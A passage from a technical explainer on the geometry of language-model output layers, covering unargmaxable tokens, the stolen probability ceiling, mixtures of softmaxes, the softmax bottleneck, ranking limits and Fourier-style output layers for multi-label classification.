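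The offset acts like a bias. The logit of token t is

w_t·h = w_t·(γ ⊙ u) + w_t·β

The last term is the same in every context, so it works like a bias of w_t·β. But this bias can't make an interior token the top prediction. If w_t = Σ α_i w_i, then w_t·β = Σ α_i (w_i·β), so the token's bias equals the weighted average of the others' biases. A separate output bias can exceed that average because its values can be set independently of the output vectors.

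An interior token remains unargmaxable under LayerNorm, but a token outside the hull may be unargmaxable too.

The toy vocabulary is an extreme case of this, because in two dimensions LayerNorm allows only two values of u, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), if we ignore ε. With scales of 1 and no offset, A comes first at one and B at the other, so C never comes first, although it is a corner of the hull. An offset of (−1, 0) moves the two hidden states to (0, −1) and (−2, 1). C now comes first at (0, −1) and B at (−2, 1), so A can't come first.

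We can get an exact condition by applying 苏's formula to u instead of h. For any set of weights α, let Δ = w_t − Σ α_i w_i, and let P be the operation that subtracts the mean from a vector's entries. Without a separate output bias, the layer permits a hidden state that puts token t first if and only if

√d · |P(γ ⊙ Δ)| + Δ·β > 0

for every α. This includes the shorter vectors u that a positive ε allows. An interior token fails because some α makes Δ zero. A token outside the hull can fail because of the offset. For A with β = (−1, 0), putting all the weight on C gives Δ = (3, 2). The first term is then 1 and the second is −3, so the condition fails.

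With hundreds of dimensions, losing one is less drastic, but the offset still restricts the directions hidden states can take. If no scale γ_j is zero, every hidden state h satisfies Σ h_j/γ_j = Σ β_j/γ_j, where β_j is the offset. If this sum is positive, no hidden state can point in a direction where Σ h_j/γ_j is zero or negative, which rules out half of all directions. If it is zero, all hidden states lie in a hyperplane through the origin.

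### Which models use which

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm with an offset. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families use RMSNorm instead, as do most other open-weight language models released after 2023. Developers switched mainly for efficiency. Zhang and Sennrich had found that subtracting the mean took noticeable computation and added little to model quality. Raschka's gallery shows that developers were still using RMSNorm in October 2026, for example inside the blocks of Domyn Edge and of new models from Liquid AI and Aleph Alpha.

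Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the final normalisation layer constrains a model's outputs in this way. They collected outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss, and measured how far each one was from each model's ellipsoid. Every output was closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude.

The type of normalisation affects how to interpret a hull test that uses only the unembedding matrix. Pappalardo applied such a test to GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The Llama and Qwen models have RMSNorm and no output bias, so if a token passes, the final layers allow some hidden state for which it is the top prediction. For GPT-2, passing the test doesn't guarantee even that, which matters for the dispute over its glitch tokens.

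### Biases that users set

Users can add output biases to a model that has none. OpenAI's API, for example, has a logit_bias parameter that lets users add a number to the logit of a chosen token, which is mathematically equivalent to b_t. Like the presence penalty, this doesn't change which tokens are argmaxable from the model's own logits, but it can make an interior token the top prediction. Finlayson and colleagues mention the parameter because it also lets users work out the probability of any token.

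How large the bias must be depends on the length of the hidden states. Suppose the toy model has RMSNorm with scales of 1, so that every hidden state has length √2, ignoring ε. A small positive bias on D is no longer enough, because it makes D win only near h = 0, and no hidden state is that close to the origin. D needs a bias above 1.18 to come first at any hidden state. Above 2.12, it scores higher than A at every hidden state. Above 3.54, D comes first at every hidden state, so none of the three corners of the hull can ever win.

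## Stolen probability: the ceiling on an interior token's probability

An interior token can never be the top prediction, and its probability can never be close to 1. Demeter and colleagues named this the stolen probability effect, because the positions of the output vectors alone shift probability from words inside the hull to words on it. In their example, "America" is a fairly infrequent word, and if its output vector were inside the hull, the model couldn't give it a high probability even after "the United States of".

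Their appendix refines the 50% limit that holds for any unargmaxable token. If word i scores at least as high as the interior word t at a hidden state h, then

p_t ≤ 1/(1 + exp(h·(w_i − w_t))) ≤ 1/2

They add that every word has probability 1/V at h = 0, and that the probability of a strictly interior word falls to zero as h grows longer. Without bias terms, we can calculate exactly how high the interior word's probability can rise between these two extremes.

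### A geometric mean of the neighbours

Suppose w_t = Σ α_i w_i, with the usual weights. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the token's logit minus a quantity that is the same for all tokens. Token t's logit is the weighted average of the other logits, and the weights sum to one, so the same relation holds for the log-probabilities:

ln p_t = Σ α_i ln p_i, or p_t = Π p_i^α_i

The probability of an interior token is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities of its neighbours, the tokens with positive weights. In the toy vocabulary, D = ½A + ¼B + ¼C, so D's probability is the square root of A's times the fourth roots of B's and C's. At h = (1, 1), A, B and C have probabilities of 62.6%, 23.0% and 0.4%, so D has 14.0%, as in the first table.

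A geometric mean is small whenever one of the numbers being averaged is tiny, so D can only have a substantial probability when A, B and C all do, and those three then take up most of the total. Conversely, if A, B and C are all likely, D must be likely too, even if it makes no sense in the context.

### The entropy ceiling

How high p_t can go depends on how evenly the weights α_i are spread. The usual measure of this is their entropy, H = −Σ α_i ln α_i, in nats. It is 0 when one neighbour has all the weight and ln n when n neighbours share it equally.

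The neighbours' probabilities add up to at most 1 − p_t. A weighted arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean with the same weights, so

1 − p_t ≥ Σ α_i (p_i/α_i) ≥ Π (p_i/α_i)^α_i = p_t·e^H

Rearranging gives the ceiling:

p_t ≤ 1/(1 + e^H)

| Position of the output vector | Weights | H | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as another token's | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Midway between two tokens | ½, ½ | 0.69 | 33.3% |
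| D in the toy vocabulary | ½, ¼, ¼ | 1.04 | 26.1% |
| Average of 100 tokens | 1/100 each | 4.61 | 0.99% |

D's probability reaches its ceiling of 26.1% at h = (0.231, 0). A has 36.9% there, and B and C have 18.5% each, so D ranks second.

In a large vocabulary, there are usually many ways to write w_t as a convex combination. Each gives a valid ceiling, and the combination with the highest entropy gives the lowest one. A strictly interior token can reach that lowest ceiling. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the weights with the highest entropy are proportional to exp(w_i·h) for some hidden state h. At that h, the other tokens' probabilities are proportional to the weights, so both inequalities above become equalities. The ceiling is never below 1/V, since every token has probability 1/V at h = 0.

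The ceiling also sets a minimum for the model's error on interior tokens. Researchers usually report a language model's error as perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p over the words that came next. A model that chose evenly among 100 words would have a perplexity of 100. On an interior token, perplexity can't be lower than 1 + e^H, so a text in which every next word was D would have a perplexity of at least 3.83.

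### What raises or lowers the ceiling

Temperature doesn't affect the ceiling, because dividing the logits by a number is the same as rescaling h. Top-k sampling can raise it. At the hidden state where D has 26.1%, keeping only the top two tokens removes B and C and raises D's probability to 41.4%. D still can't pass 50%, because top-k always keeps the top token, which is at least as probable as D.

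A normalisation layer can keep a token's actual maximum probability below the ceiling. With RMSNorm and scales of 1, every hidden state in the toy model has length √2, so none can equal the short vector (0.231, 0). D's probability can then reach at most about 14%.

If the model has bias terms, let β = b_t − Σ α_i b_i, the token's bias minus the weighted average of its neighbours' biases. The geometric mean is then multiplied by e^β, and the ceiling becomes 1/(1 + e^(H−β)). If D has a bias of 1 and the other tokens have none, its ceiling is 49.0%. D needs a bias above 1.04 for its ceiling to exceed 50%.

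### Mixing several softmaxes doesn't help

The arithmetic mean gives another inequality, p_t ≤ Σ α_i p_i, which still holds when distributions are averaged. This matters for the mixture of softmaxes (MoS), a design from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017). It computes several hidden states for each context, turns each into a probability distribution and takes a weighted average of the distributions. Every softmax uses the same output vectors.

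Let P_t be the averaged probability of token t. If w_t is a convex combination of the others, the inequality holds in every softmax with the same weights α, so it also holds for the average:

P_t ≤ Σ α_i P_i ≤ max_i P_i

So an interior token can't come first in the mixture either. Its ceiling doesn't change, because an average of numbers below 26.1% is also below 26.1%. This argument holds only if the mixture's components share the same output vectors. In a design such as onóna, which has two unembedding matrices, a token could be interior in one and a corner in the other.

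Mixing can even push an interior token further down relative to its neighbours. By Hölder's inequality, the average of several geometric means is at most the geometric mean of the averages, so P_t ≤ Π P_i^α_i. A single softmax puts token t exactly at its neighbours' geometric mean, and a mixture puts it there or lower. For example, take an equal mixture of the distributions at h = (2, 0) and h = (−2, 0):

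| Token | h = (2, 0) | h = (−2, 0) | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.8% | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| B | 0.2% | 48.7% | 24.5% |
| C | 0.2% | 48.7% | 24.5% |
| D | 4.7% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

If a single softmax had A, B and C in these proportions, D would have to get about 26%. The mixture therefore helps A, B and C, because it lets the model favour these surrounding words without also favouring D in the middle. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) credits Chang and McCallum with a geometric argument that a single hidden state can't put high probability on several words whose vectors surround an interfering one. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) describes the same remedy, in which the model can use one hidden state for "king" and another for "woman" if both are plausible.

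### How often an interior token can appear

Averaging over contexts works like averaging over softmaxes. If a model samples at temperature 1, a token's expected frequency is its average probability over all positions in the output. An interior token's expected frequency therefore can't exceed the weighted average of its neighbours' expected frequencies or, by Hölder's inequality, even their weighted geometric mean.

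The second limit can be much lower. Suppose A makes up 0.5% of a model's output and B and C make up 0.01% each. The weighted arithmetic mean is 0.255%, but the weighted geometric mean, which is the most that D can have, is 0.071%.

A model that reproduces the word frequencies of its training text therefore can't have its most common token strictly inside the hull, because each interior token must have at least one neighbour that is at least as common. Rare tokens easily meet this condition, which fits Grivas and colleagues' finding that infrequent tokens were the most likely to be unargmaxable, or at least the hardest to prove argmaxable.

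Measurements of output vectors are consistent with this. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that the logarithm of a token's average output probability is close to a linear function of its output vector, and that models learn token frequencies very early in training. If the relation were exactly linear, an interior token's average probability would equal the geometric mean of its neighbours' averages, which is the highest value it can take. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* plotted vector length against frequency in OLMo-1B, an open research model, after 20 billion tokens of training. Length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined. Rare tokens therefore tend to have short vectors, though a short vector isn't always an interior one.

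### The 2020 experiments

Demeter and colleagues looked for the effect in two kinds of recurrent network, the leading design for language models before transformers. They trained AWD-LSTM, a standard single-softmax model of the time, and Yang and colleagues' MoS model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 33,278 words. Both models were trained with hidden dimensions of 50, 100 and 200. The researchers then used an approximate algorithm to label each word as interior or non-interior.

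For each word, the researchers recorded the highest probability that the model gave it anywhere in the training text. They used the training text to learn what the models could express rather than how well they generalised. They then averaged this maximum over the 500 highest-scoring words in each group.

| Model | d | Test perplexity | Words labelled interior | Interior | Non-interior | Random | Trigram |
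|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 141.8 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 97.8 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% | 31.3% | 15.6% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 81.6 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% | 43.3% | 12.5% |
| MoS | 50 | 76.8 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 76.5% | 22.9% | 16.8% |
| MoS | 100 | 67.4 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 92.9% | 50.5% | 22.6% |
| MoS | 200 | 64.2 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 97.3% | 51.4% | 30.9% |

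The "random" column is for a set of words the same size as the interior set, drawn from the whole vocabulary. The last column is for a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences and has no output vectors, so it has no hull. In five of the six cases, it gave the interior words much higher maximum probabilities than the neural models did. The smallest AWD-LSTM hardly raised the probabilities of its interior words above 1/V, which is 0.003% for this vocabulary.

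Demeter and colleagues also tried to compensate for the ceiling. They blended the trigram model, with a weight of 0.2, into the MoS model with d = 100, but only in contexts that had come before an interior word in the training text. Test perplexity fell from 645.6 to 306.7 on the interior words, but only from 67.4 to 67.0 overall. On the training text, it fell from 700.0 to 157.2 on the interior words and from 34.8 to 33.6 overall.

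### How much of this is stolen probability?

The number of words labelled interior is weak evidence of how many really were. Demeter and colleagues set the algorithm's adjustable angle separately for each model, to the lowest value that labelled at least 1,000 words as interior, so every model was bound to have that many labelled words. The angle they needed grew with d for both kinds of model.

We can't tell from a word's low maximum probability whether its vector is inside the hull or slightly outside it. Rare words would have low maxima in either case, because a small network has few chances to learn when to predict a word that occurs only a handful of times. The length of the hidden states also limits the maximum. Yang and colleagues pass theirs through a tanh function, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so with d = 100 no hidden state is longer than 10. If a word's vector is 0.05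 outside the hull of the others, its logit can then exceed its closest competitor's by at most 0.5 (leaving biases aside), which limits its probability to 62%. With more competitors close behind, the limit is far lower.

The 40.0% in the last row is the hardest figure to reconcile with the geometry. An interior word without a helpful bias can't exceed 50%, so for 500 such words to average 40%, at least 200 of them must exceed a third. The entropy ceiling allows that only if a single neighbour has more than half the weight in every combination that produces the word's vector. It is hard to believe that 200 words in a 200-dimensional model were all so close to being duplicates, and that the model also gave them probabilities near their ceilings. Biases could raise the ceiling, but in the d = 100 model the interior words had slightly lower biases on average than the others, which would tend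 to lower it. More likely, the algorithm mislabelled many words as interior. In the same row, the trigram model is at 30.9%, lower than the neural model, even though the neural model was expected to be at a disadvantage.

Demeter and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm was approximate, but offered the random set as evidence that it had detected something real. In every model, the interior words had lower maximum probabilities than the random words, by a factor of about 2,000 in the smallest AWD-LSTM. The size of the set can't explain this difference, but the rarity of the interior words could, since a random set includes common words.

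They also checked whether the algorithm was just picking out short vectors. In the MoS model with d = 100, the interior words had vectors with lengths between 1.4 and 2.6. Within that range, the average maximum probability was 1.4% for interior words and 4.1% for non-interior ones, so the label carries some information beyond length. But 4.1% is also very low, even though the effect should not apply to non-interior words. Most of the shortfall seems to be associated with short vectors, and probably with rarity, whether or not the words are interior. Comparing words matched by frequency would have been more informative.

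The result from the blended model has a similar weakness. The large gain on interior words doesn't show that the geometry is the cause, because trigram counts can help with any rare word that a small network has learned badly. Demeter and colleagues didn't report the same test on equally rare words that aren't interior.

The experiments show that small recurrent models gave thousands of words far less probability than simple counts would, and that the shortfall shrank as d grew. Demeter and colleagues noted the trend and suggested that larger vocabularies might partly offset it. In the master's thesis *Stolen Attention in Transformers* (2024), whose committee included Demeter and Downey, Williams expected the effect on output probabilities to become marginal in large models, because a vector with thousands of entries is likely to stick out of the hull in at least one direction.

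### The same ceiling in attention

Williams therefore turned to attention, where the vectors have far fewer dimensions. Attention also applies a softmax to dot products, so by the derivation above, a key that is a convex combination of other keys gets the geometric mean of their attention weights. Williams trained four transformers with 54.2 million parameters each and computed exact hulls for the two whose heads used 4 and 8 dimensions. Tokens mostly had a higher maximum attention weight when their key was a corner than when it was interior. This pattern was stronger with 8 dimensions, even though fewer keys were interior there.

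Williams then replaced the dot product in the 8-dimensional model with the negative squared distance between query and key. Since −|q − k|² = 2q·k − |k|² − |q|², and the last term is the same for every key, this is equivalent to doubling the dot product and adding a bias of −|k|². Every distinct key can then score highest, as it does when q = k. Accuracy on 500 science questions rose from 35.2% to 40.4%, a difference of 26 questions in a single training run, but the pre-training loss didn't improve. A model with ordinary dot products and larger heads scored 42.0%.

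### Did mixtures of softmaxes work by easing the effect?

In the 2020 results, interior words reached much higher probabilities in the MoS models than in AWD-LSTM. With d = 100, their average maximum probability was 8.6% in MoS and 0.018% in AWD-LSTM. Demeter and colleagues speculated that MoS might have lower perplexity partly because it eases the stolen probability effect.

Mixing can't do so directly, because for a given set of output vectors it leaves an interior word's ceiling unchanged and can only lower the word's probability relative to its neighbours. The conjecture could still be true if training with a mixture led the model to place fewer words inside the hull. The counts of interior words don't show whether this happens, because they depend on an angle tuned separately for each model.

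The gain from MoS may also be smaller than it first appeared. Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021), in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, pointed out that the MoS models had used different training settings from the AWD-LSTM baseline, including a smaller batch size and a larger vector feeding the output layer (620 numbers instead of 400). When they gave both models about 17.5 million parameters and tuned each on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, test perplexity was 56.39 for MoS and 56.45 for the single softmax, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). They didn't repeat this matched comparison on WikiText-2, the text that Demeter and colleagues used, where perplexity with the original settings had been 61.96 for MoS and 64.63 for the single softmax.

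A later test separates the two effects more cleanly. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* examined a transformer with 268 million parameters and found no unargmaxable words. Adding mixtures of two to five softmaxes to its usual output still lowered perplexity, from 21.75 to between 21.32 and 21.50. This small gain can't have come from letting unargmaxable words become the top prediction, because there were none. The paper had also proposed stolen probability as the reason why looking up similar contexts in the training data improves a model, but dropped the idea because the look-up cut perplexity to 19.17 in a model without unargmaxable words.

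Yang and colleagues had a different explanation for their gains, the softmax bottleneck, which concerns the number of dimensions in the output layer. Demeter and colleagues stressed that stolen probability depends on how the vectors are arranged within those dimensions.

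## What a narrow output layer rules out and what it does not

A probability distribution over V tokens has V − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to one. The hidden state has only d numbers. When d is less than V − 1, an output layer without bias terms can't produce every distribution, but the limits this imposes depend on what we need the layer to do.

| What we ask for | Can a layer with d < V − 1 provide it? |
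|---|---|
| Every probability distribution | No |
| Every ranking of the whole vocabulary | No |
| Every token in first place | Yes, if d is at least 2 |
| Any k tokens in the top k places, in any order | Yes, if d is at least 2k |

"Yes" means that some arrangement of the output vectors works, but training may produce one that doesn't. In the toy vocabulary, for example, D is never the top prediction even though d is 2.

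### Exact distributions

In the toy vocabulary, D's probability is always the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities of A, B and C. More generally, if numbers c_t add up to zero and Σ c_t w_t = 0, then Σ c_t ln p_t = 0 in every context. For V output vectors in general position in d dimensions, there are V − 1 − d independent equations of this kind. The toy vocabulary has one, and gpt-oss-20b would have 198,207.

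Yang and colleagues worked out when such equations make a model wrong about language. Their argument uses a table of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of a table is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. A model's table of logits has rank at most d, because each row is a combination of the same d columns of the unembedding matrix. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which raises the rank by at most one. So if the true table has a rank above d + 1, the model gives the wrong distribution in at least one context, whatever network computes the hidden states. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) also states the converse, that an exact fit exists if all the true probabilities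 are positive and the true table's rank is at most d + 1.

For example, take four words and four contexts, where each context gives a different word 70% probability and the other three 10% each. This table has rank 4, so an exact fit needs three dimensions. In two dimensions, we can put the output vectors at the corners of a square, (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and point a hidden state of length 1.63 at the favoured word's vector. The model then ranks the right word first and gives it the right probability, 70%, but it gives the words at the two neighbouring corners 13.7% each and the word at the opposite corner 2.7%, instead of 10% each.

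Yang and colleagues hypothesise that natural language has a high-rank table, and the evidence that the bottleneck hurts real models is mixed. Their mixture of softmaxes was designed to avoid the bottleneck, but its advantage disappeared in the matched comparison on Penn Treebank. Grivas and colleagues cite a 2013 speech recogniser whose developers deliberately made the output layer low-rank. This cut the system's parameters by 30% to 50% without raising its word error rate.

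Some remedies for the bottleneck have no effect on unargmaxable tokens. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) proposes passing each logit through a learned increasing function before softmax. This can raise the rank of the table, but like the tanh in Gemma 4, it keeps the tokens in the same order, so a token that could never come first still can't.

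The bottleneck also makes different truths look the same to the model. For a given true distribution p*, the hidden state with the lowest expected loss satisfies

Σ p_t w_t = Σ p*_t w_t

because the gradient of the loss with respect to h is the difference between the two sides. The model therefore matches the average output vector and nothing else. Suppose that in one context the next word is always D, and in another it is A half the time and B or C a quarter of the time each. Both averages are (0.5, 0), so both contexts have the same best hidden state. It is the one at which D reaches its ceiling, ranking behind A and ahead of B and C.

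This is a problem for sampling methods that discard tokens below a probability threshold. In the first context only D is right, but any threshold that keeps D also keeps A. In the second only D is wrong, but any threshold that drops D also drops B and C. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) points out that, in general, no threshold can remove a bad token while keeping a good one that has a lower probability. It proposes using the unembedding matrix to identify tokens whose probabilities may be wrong because of the bottleneck, however high or low those probabilities are.

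### Full rankings

A two-dimensional output layer can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four tokens, or 18 if it has biases. Grivas and colleagues explain these counts by slicing the space of logits.

Each point in this space is a list of V logits. The points where two given tokens tie form a hyperplane, and the hyperplanes for all pairs divide the space into V! regions, one for each ranking of the tokens. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the ranking, so we can drop one dimension. For four tokens, this leaves six planes that meet at a point and cut three-dimensional space into 24 wedges. With d = 2 and no biases, the logits that the layer can produce form a flat sheet that goes through that point and passes through 12 of the wedges. Each token comes first in six of the 24 wedges, and in the toy vocabulary the sheet misses all six in which D comes first.

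Bias terms move the sheet away from the meeting point, so it passes through 18 wedges. Changing the output vectors tilts the sheet and changes which rankings are possible. The number of possible rankings stays the same as long as the vectors are in general position, a result that Grivas and colleagues credit to Cover.

The counts obey a simple recurrence. If Q(V, d) is the number of possible rankings,

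Q(V, d) = Q(V − 1, d) + (V − 1)·Q(V − 1, d − 1)

Without biases, a single dimension allows two rankings, one the reverse of the other, so Q(4, 2) = 6 + 3·2 = 12. With biases, three tokens in one dimension have four rankings, which gives 6 + 3·4 = 18. For ten tokens, the counts are:

| d | Without biases | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 46 |
| 2 | 90 | 916 |
| 3 | 1,742 | 10,366 |
| 5 | 128,288 | 342,964 |
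| 8 | 2,903,040 | 3,265,920 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |

Nine dimensions are enough to produce all 10! rankings of ten tokens, but with fewer, some rankings are impossible. At the size of gpt-oss-20b, nearly all are impossible. Its 201,088 tokens have about 10^979,000 rankings, but the hyperplanes where two tokens tie can form fewer than 10^21,000 regions in 2,880 dimensions, and each region has only one ranking.

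Most of these lost rankings don't matter, since they differ from rankings the model can produce only in the order of tokens that no sensible text would contain at that point. An unargmaxable token is a more serious loss, because the model can't produce any ranking that puts it first.

### Two dimensions are enough for every token to win

Godey and Artzi prove that every token can be the top prediction even when d = 2. They place all V output vectors at distinct points on a circle of radius 1 and set the hidden state to h = αw_t. Token t is then the top prediction for every positive α. Its probability is 1/V at α = 0 and approaches 1 as α grows, so by continuity it takes every value in between. The most likely token in any context has a true probability of at least 1/V, so the model can rank it first and match its probability as closely as desired. The same construction works in more than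 two dimensions if the other coordinates are zero.

The proof assumes that the network can produce any hidden state in any context. If it can, a narrow output layer need not cause any mistakes in greedy decoding.

In one dimension without biases, only the tokens at the two ends of the line can have the highest score. Adding biases makes it possible for every token to be the top prediction. For example, if the tokens are numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with w_t = t and b_t = −t², then token t has the highest score at h = 2t.

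The circle is nevertheless useless in practice. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens spaced evenly, neighbouring vectors are θ = 0.000125 radians apart. When h points at token t, the lead over each neighbour is

|h|(1 − cos θ) ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻⁹·|h|

The hidden state must have a length of about 100 million to give token t a probability of one half. In GPT-2 small, LayerNorm produces vectors of length 28 before applying the learned scales. At a length of 28, the top token on the circle would have a probability of 0.026%.

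Increasing the magnitude of the hidden state h wouldn't solve the problem on ordinary hardware. Whatever the magnitude, the scores of neighbouring tokens differ by less than 1 part in 100 million, while 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 parts in 100 million apart. The computer would therefore round the top token and its neighbours to the same score.

As the number of dimensions grows, the hidden state needed to give a token a high probability gets shorter very quickly. If the 50,257 output vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine between a token's vector and its nearest neighbour's is typically below 0.2. A hidden state of length 11 is then enough to give a token a probability of one half. Width therefore has much more effect on how high a probability a token can reach with a hidden state of a given length than on whether the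 token can be the top prediction.

### Words that cannot share the top places

When the output vectors lie on a circle, the second most likely token is always one of the most likely token's two neighbours. If GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were arranged this way, only 50,257 of their 1.26 billion pairs could take the top two places.

Chang and McCallum's 2022 argument about interfering words, which came up with mixtures of softmaxes, concerns this kind of loss. A parallelogram shows the problem most clearly. Suppose that the difference between "king" and "man" equals the difference between "queen" and "woman". Then

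w_king + w_woman = w_queen + w_man

"King" and "woman" are at opposite corners. For any hidden state, their logits have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man", so they can't both score higher than the other two. The same relation holds for the probabilities:

p_king·p_woman = p_queen·p_man

If "king" and "woman" should be equally likely in a context, the model can't give either word a probability above 25%. A test for unargmaxable tokens would not detect this limit, because all four words are vertices of the hull and the model can give any one of them a probability close to 1.

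Real output vectors don't form exact parallelograms, and even a small deviation can let the model produce a distribution that an exact parallelogram rules out. Let δ be the difference between the two sides of the vector equation. To give "king" and "woman" 49.5% each and the other two 0.5% each, the model needs δ·h = 2 ln 99, or about 9.2. With a hidden state of length 50, this is possible if δ is at least 0.18 long and h points in a suitable direction. A shorter δ requires a longer hidden state.

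Radon's theorem generalizes the crossing diagonals to every dimension. It states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. At a meeting point, a weighted average of the first group's vectors equals a weighted average of the second's. The same weighted averages of their logits are therefore equal for every h, so no h can give every token in one group a higher logit than every token in the other. The smaller group has at most (d + 2)/2 members. For four points in the plane, the split is either two against two, as in the parallelogram, or one against three, as with D.

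It follows that if a layer without biases can put any k tokens in the top k places in any order, then k is at most d/2. For gpt-oss-20b, the limit is 1,440. No matter how its developers had trained the output vectors, some group of at most 1,441 tokens could never occupy the top places together.

### How many top probabilities a layer can set

A model that samples text needs accurate probabilities for more than one token, but it has little need for them for all 200,000. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) asked how many of the most likely tokens, m, can have accurate probabilities at once. They derived bounds showing that m can be rather large even with a randomly initialised unembedding matrix, and their experiments with random and trained matrices supported this. They also derived upper limits on how many probabilities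 any trained matrix can specify. They question whether the softmax bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

The geometry of the hull helps explain why this is plausible. Suppose m tokens tie for the highest score in some direction u, all others score lower, and the m tokens' output vectors w_i are affinely independent, meaning that none lies in the flat surface through the others. Then for any target probabilities p_i, there is a vector v for which w_i·v equals ln p_i plus the same constant for each of the m tokens. Take the hidden state h = cu + v. The m tokens tie along u, so v alone sets their relative probabilities. As c grows, the probabilities of all other tokens shrink towards zero, and those of the m tokens approach their targets.

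The remaining question is how large a group can tie in this way. Random vectors of length 1 in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the sum of m of them gives each of the m tokens a score of about 1, and a small correction makes these scores equal. Every other token's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(m/d). The highest of V such scores is about √(2m ln V/d), which stays below 1 as long as

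m < d/(2 ln V)

For a random matrix the size of gpt-oss-20b's, this rough estimate puts the limit for a typical group at a little over 100 tokens. The Qwen team's recommended settings keep only the top 20 or 40 tokens at each step, so a layer like this could set every probability that the sampler uses.

However, trained output vectors aren't random, and words with related meanings may be arranged in ways that random vectors almost never are. The estimate also applies to typical groups, so it is compatible with Chang and McCallum's finding that particular groups fail. These failures matter for a real model only if modeling language requires the groups that fail.

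Researchers still describe the bottleneck as a practical limitation. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) reports that earlier work has shown it to "partly impede expressivity in practice", and cites Basri and Jacobs among its evidence. That is a one-sided reading of Basri and Jacobs's paper, since according to its title the bottleneck does not affect the most likely tokens.

### Layers that guarantee the top places

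Scaling distinct output vectors to equal length guarantees that every token can win, but Grivas notes that it also limits the arrangements a model can learn, because some polytopes (flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions) have no version whose corners all lie on a sphere. Guaranteeing more than the first place takes a more specific arrangement, which extends the circle to 2k dimensions. Each token gets its own angle t and the output vector

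(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt)

The hull of these points is called a cyclic polytope. For k = 1, it is a polygon with its corners on the circle.

As t varies, the score w·h traces a wave made of k frequencies, and the hidden state sets the strength of each. To put k chosen tokens with angles t_1, …, t_k on top, consider the product

(1 − cos(t − t_1))·(1 − cos(t − t_2))·…·(1 − cos(t − t_k))

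The product is zero at the chosen angles and positive at all others. Expanding it gives a constant plus sine and cosine terms with frequencies up to k, so some hidden state gives every token a score equal to that constant minus the product. The chosen tokens then tie for first place and all others score lower. Since any k of these vectors are affinely independent, the model can also rank the chosen tokens in any order, or approximate any probabilities for them as closely as desired.

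Grivas used a different argument to prove that all top-k rankings are possible with 2k dimensions, and conjectured that fewer are never enough. The argument from Radon's theorem confirms the conjecture for layers without biases, as long as the vocabulary has at least 2k + 1 tokens. Grivas didn't test the arrangement in a model that picks a single token, such as a language model.

*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2024) tested for a similar limit in multi-label classification, where a model can attach several labels to one input. The model assigns every label whose score is positive, so here an unargmaxable output is a combination of labels that no hidden state produces. With three labels and two dimensions, only six of the eight combinations are possible. Adding a constant column to the cyclic arrangement makes every combination of up to k labels possible with 2k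 + 1 dimensions. The scores then equal a small positive number minus the product above, so they are positive only for the chosen labels. The matrix is a truncated discrete Fourier transform, which computers can apply quickly.

They compared this Fourier layer with ordinary layers on three tasks: assigning diagnostic codes to clinical notes (MIMIC-III), subject headings to biomedical abstracts (BioASQ) and object names to photographs (OpenImages). The ordinary layers had the following numbers of argmaxable label combinations, out of those in the test sets:

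| d | MIMIC-III (3,371) | BioASQ (10,000) | OpenImages (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 229 | 880 | 2,758 |
| 50 | 1,515 | 6,498 | 8,439 |
| 100 | 3,137 | 9,951 | 9,997 |
| 200 | 3,370 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With d = 100, the ordinary layer could not assign the correct set of codes to 234 of the clinical notes, whatever the rest of the network did. The Fourier layer could produce every combination tested except five in BioASQ at d = 25. It also trained about 25% faster on the two larger tasks, partly because its constant column made it easy to start with low probabilities for all labels. On BioASQ, it predicted headings better with d = 100 than the ordinary layer did with d = 200.

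These comparisons favour the Fourier layer because d counts only its trainable columns, leaving out 161 fixed columns on MIMIC-III and 101 on the other tasks. At d = 25 on MIMIC-III, it therefore has 186 dimensions, close to the 200 at which the ordinary layer missed only one combination. Much of the improvement on the test sets may come from this extra width. But the Fourier layer's guarantee covers every combination of up to k labels, including unseen ones, while the ordinary layer's results apply only to the combinations checked.

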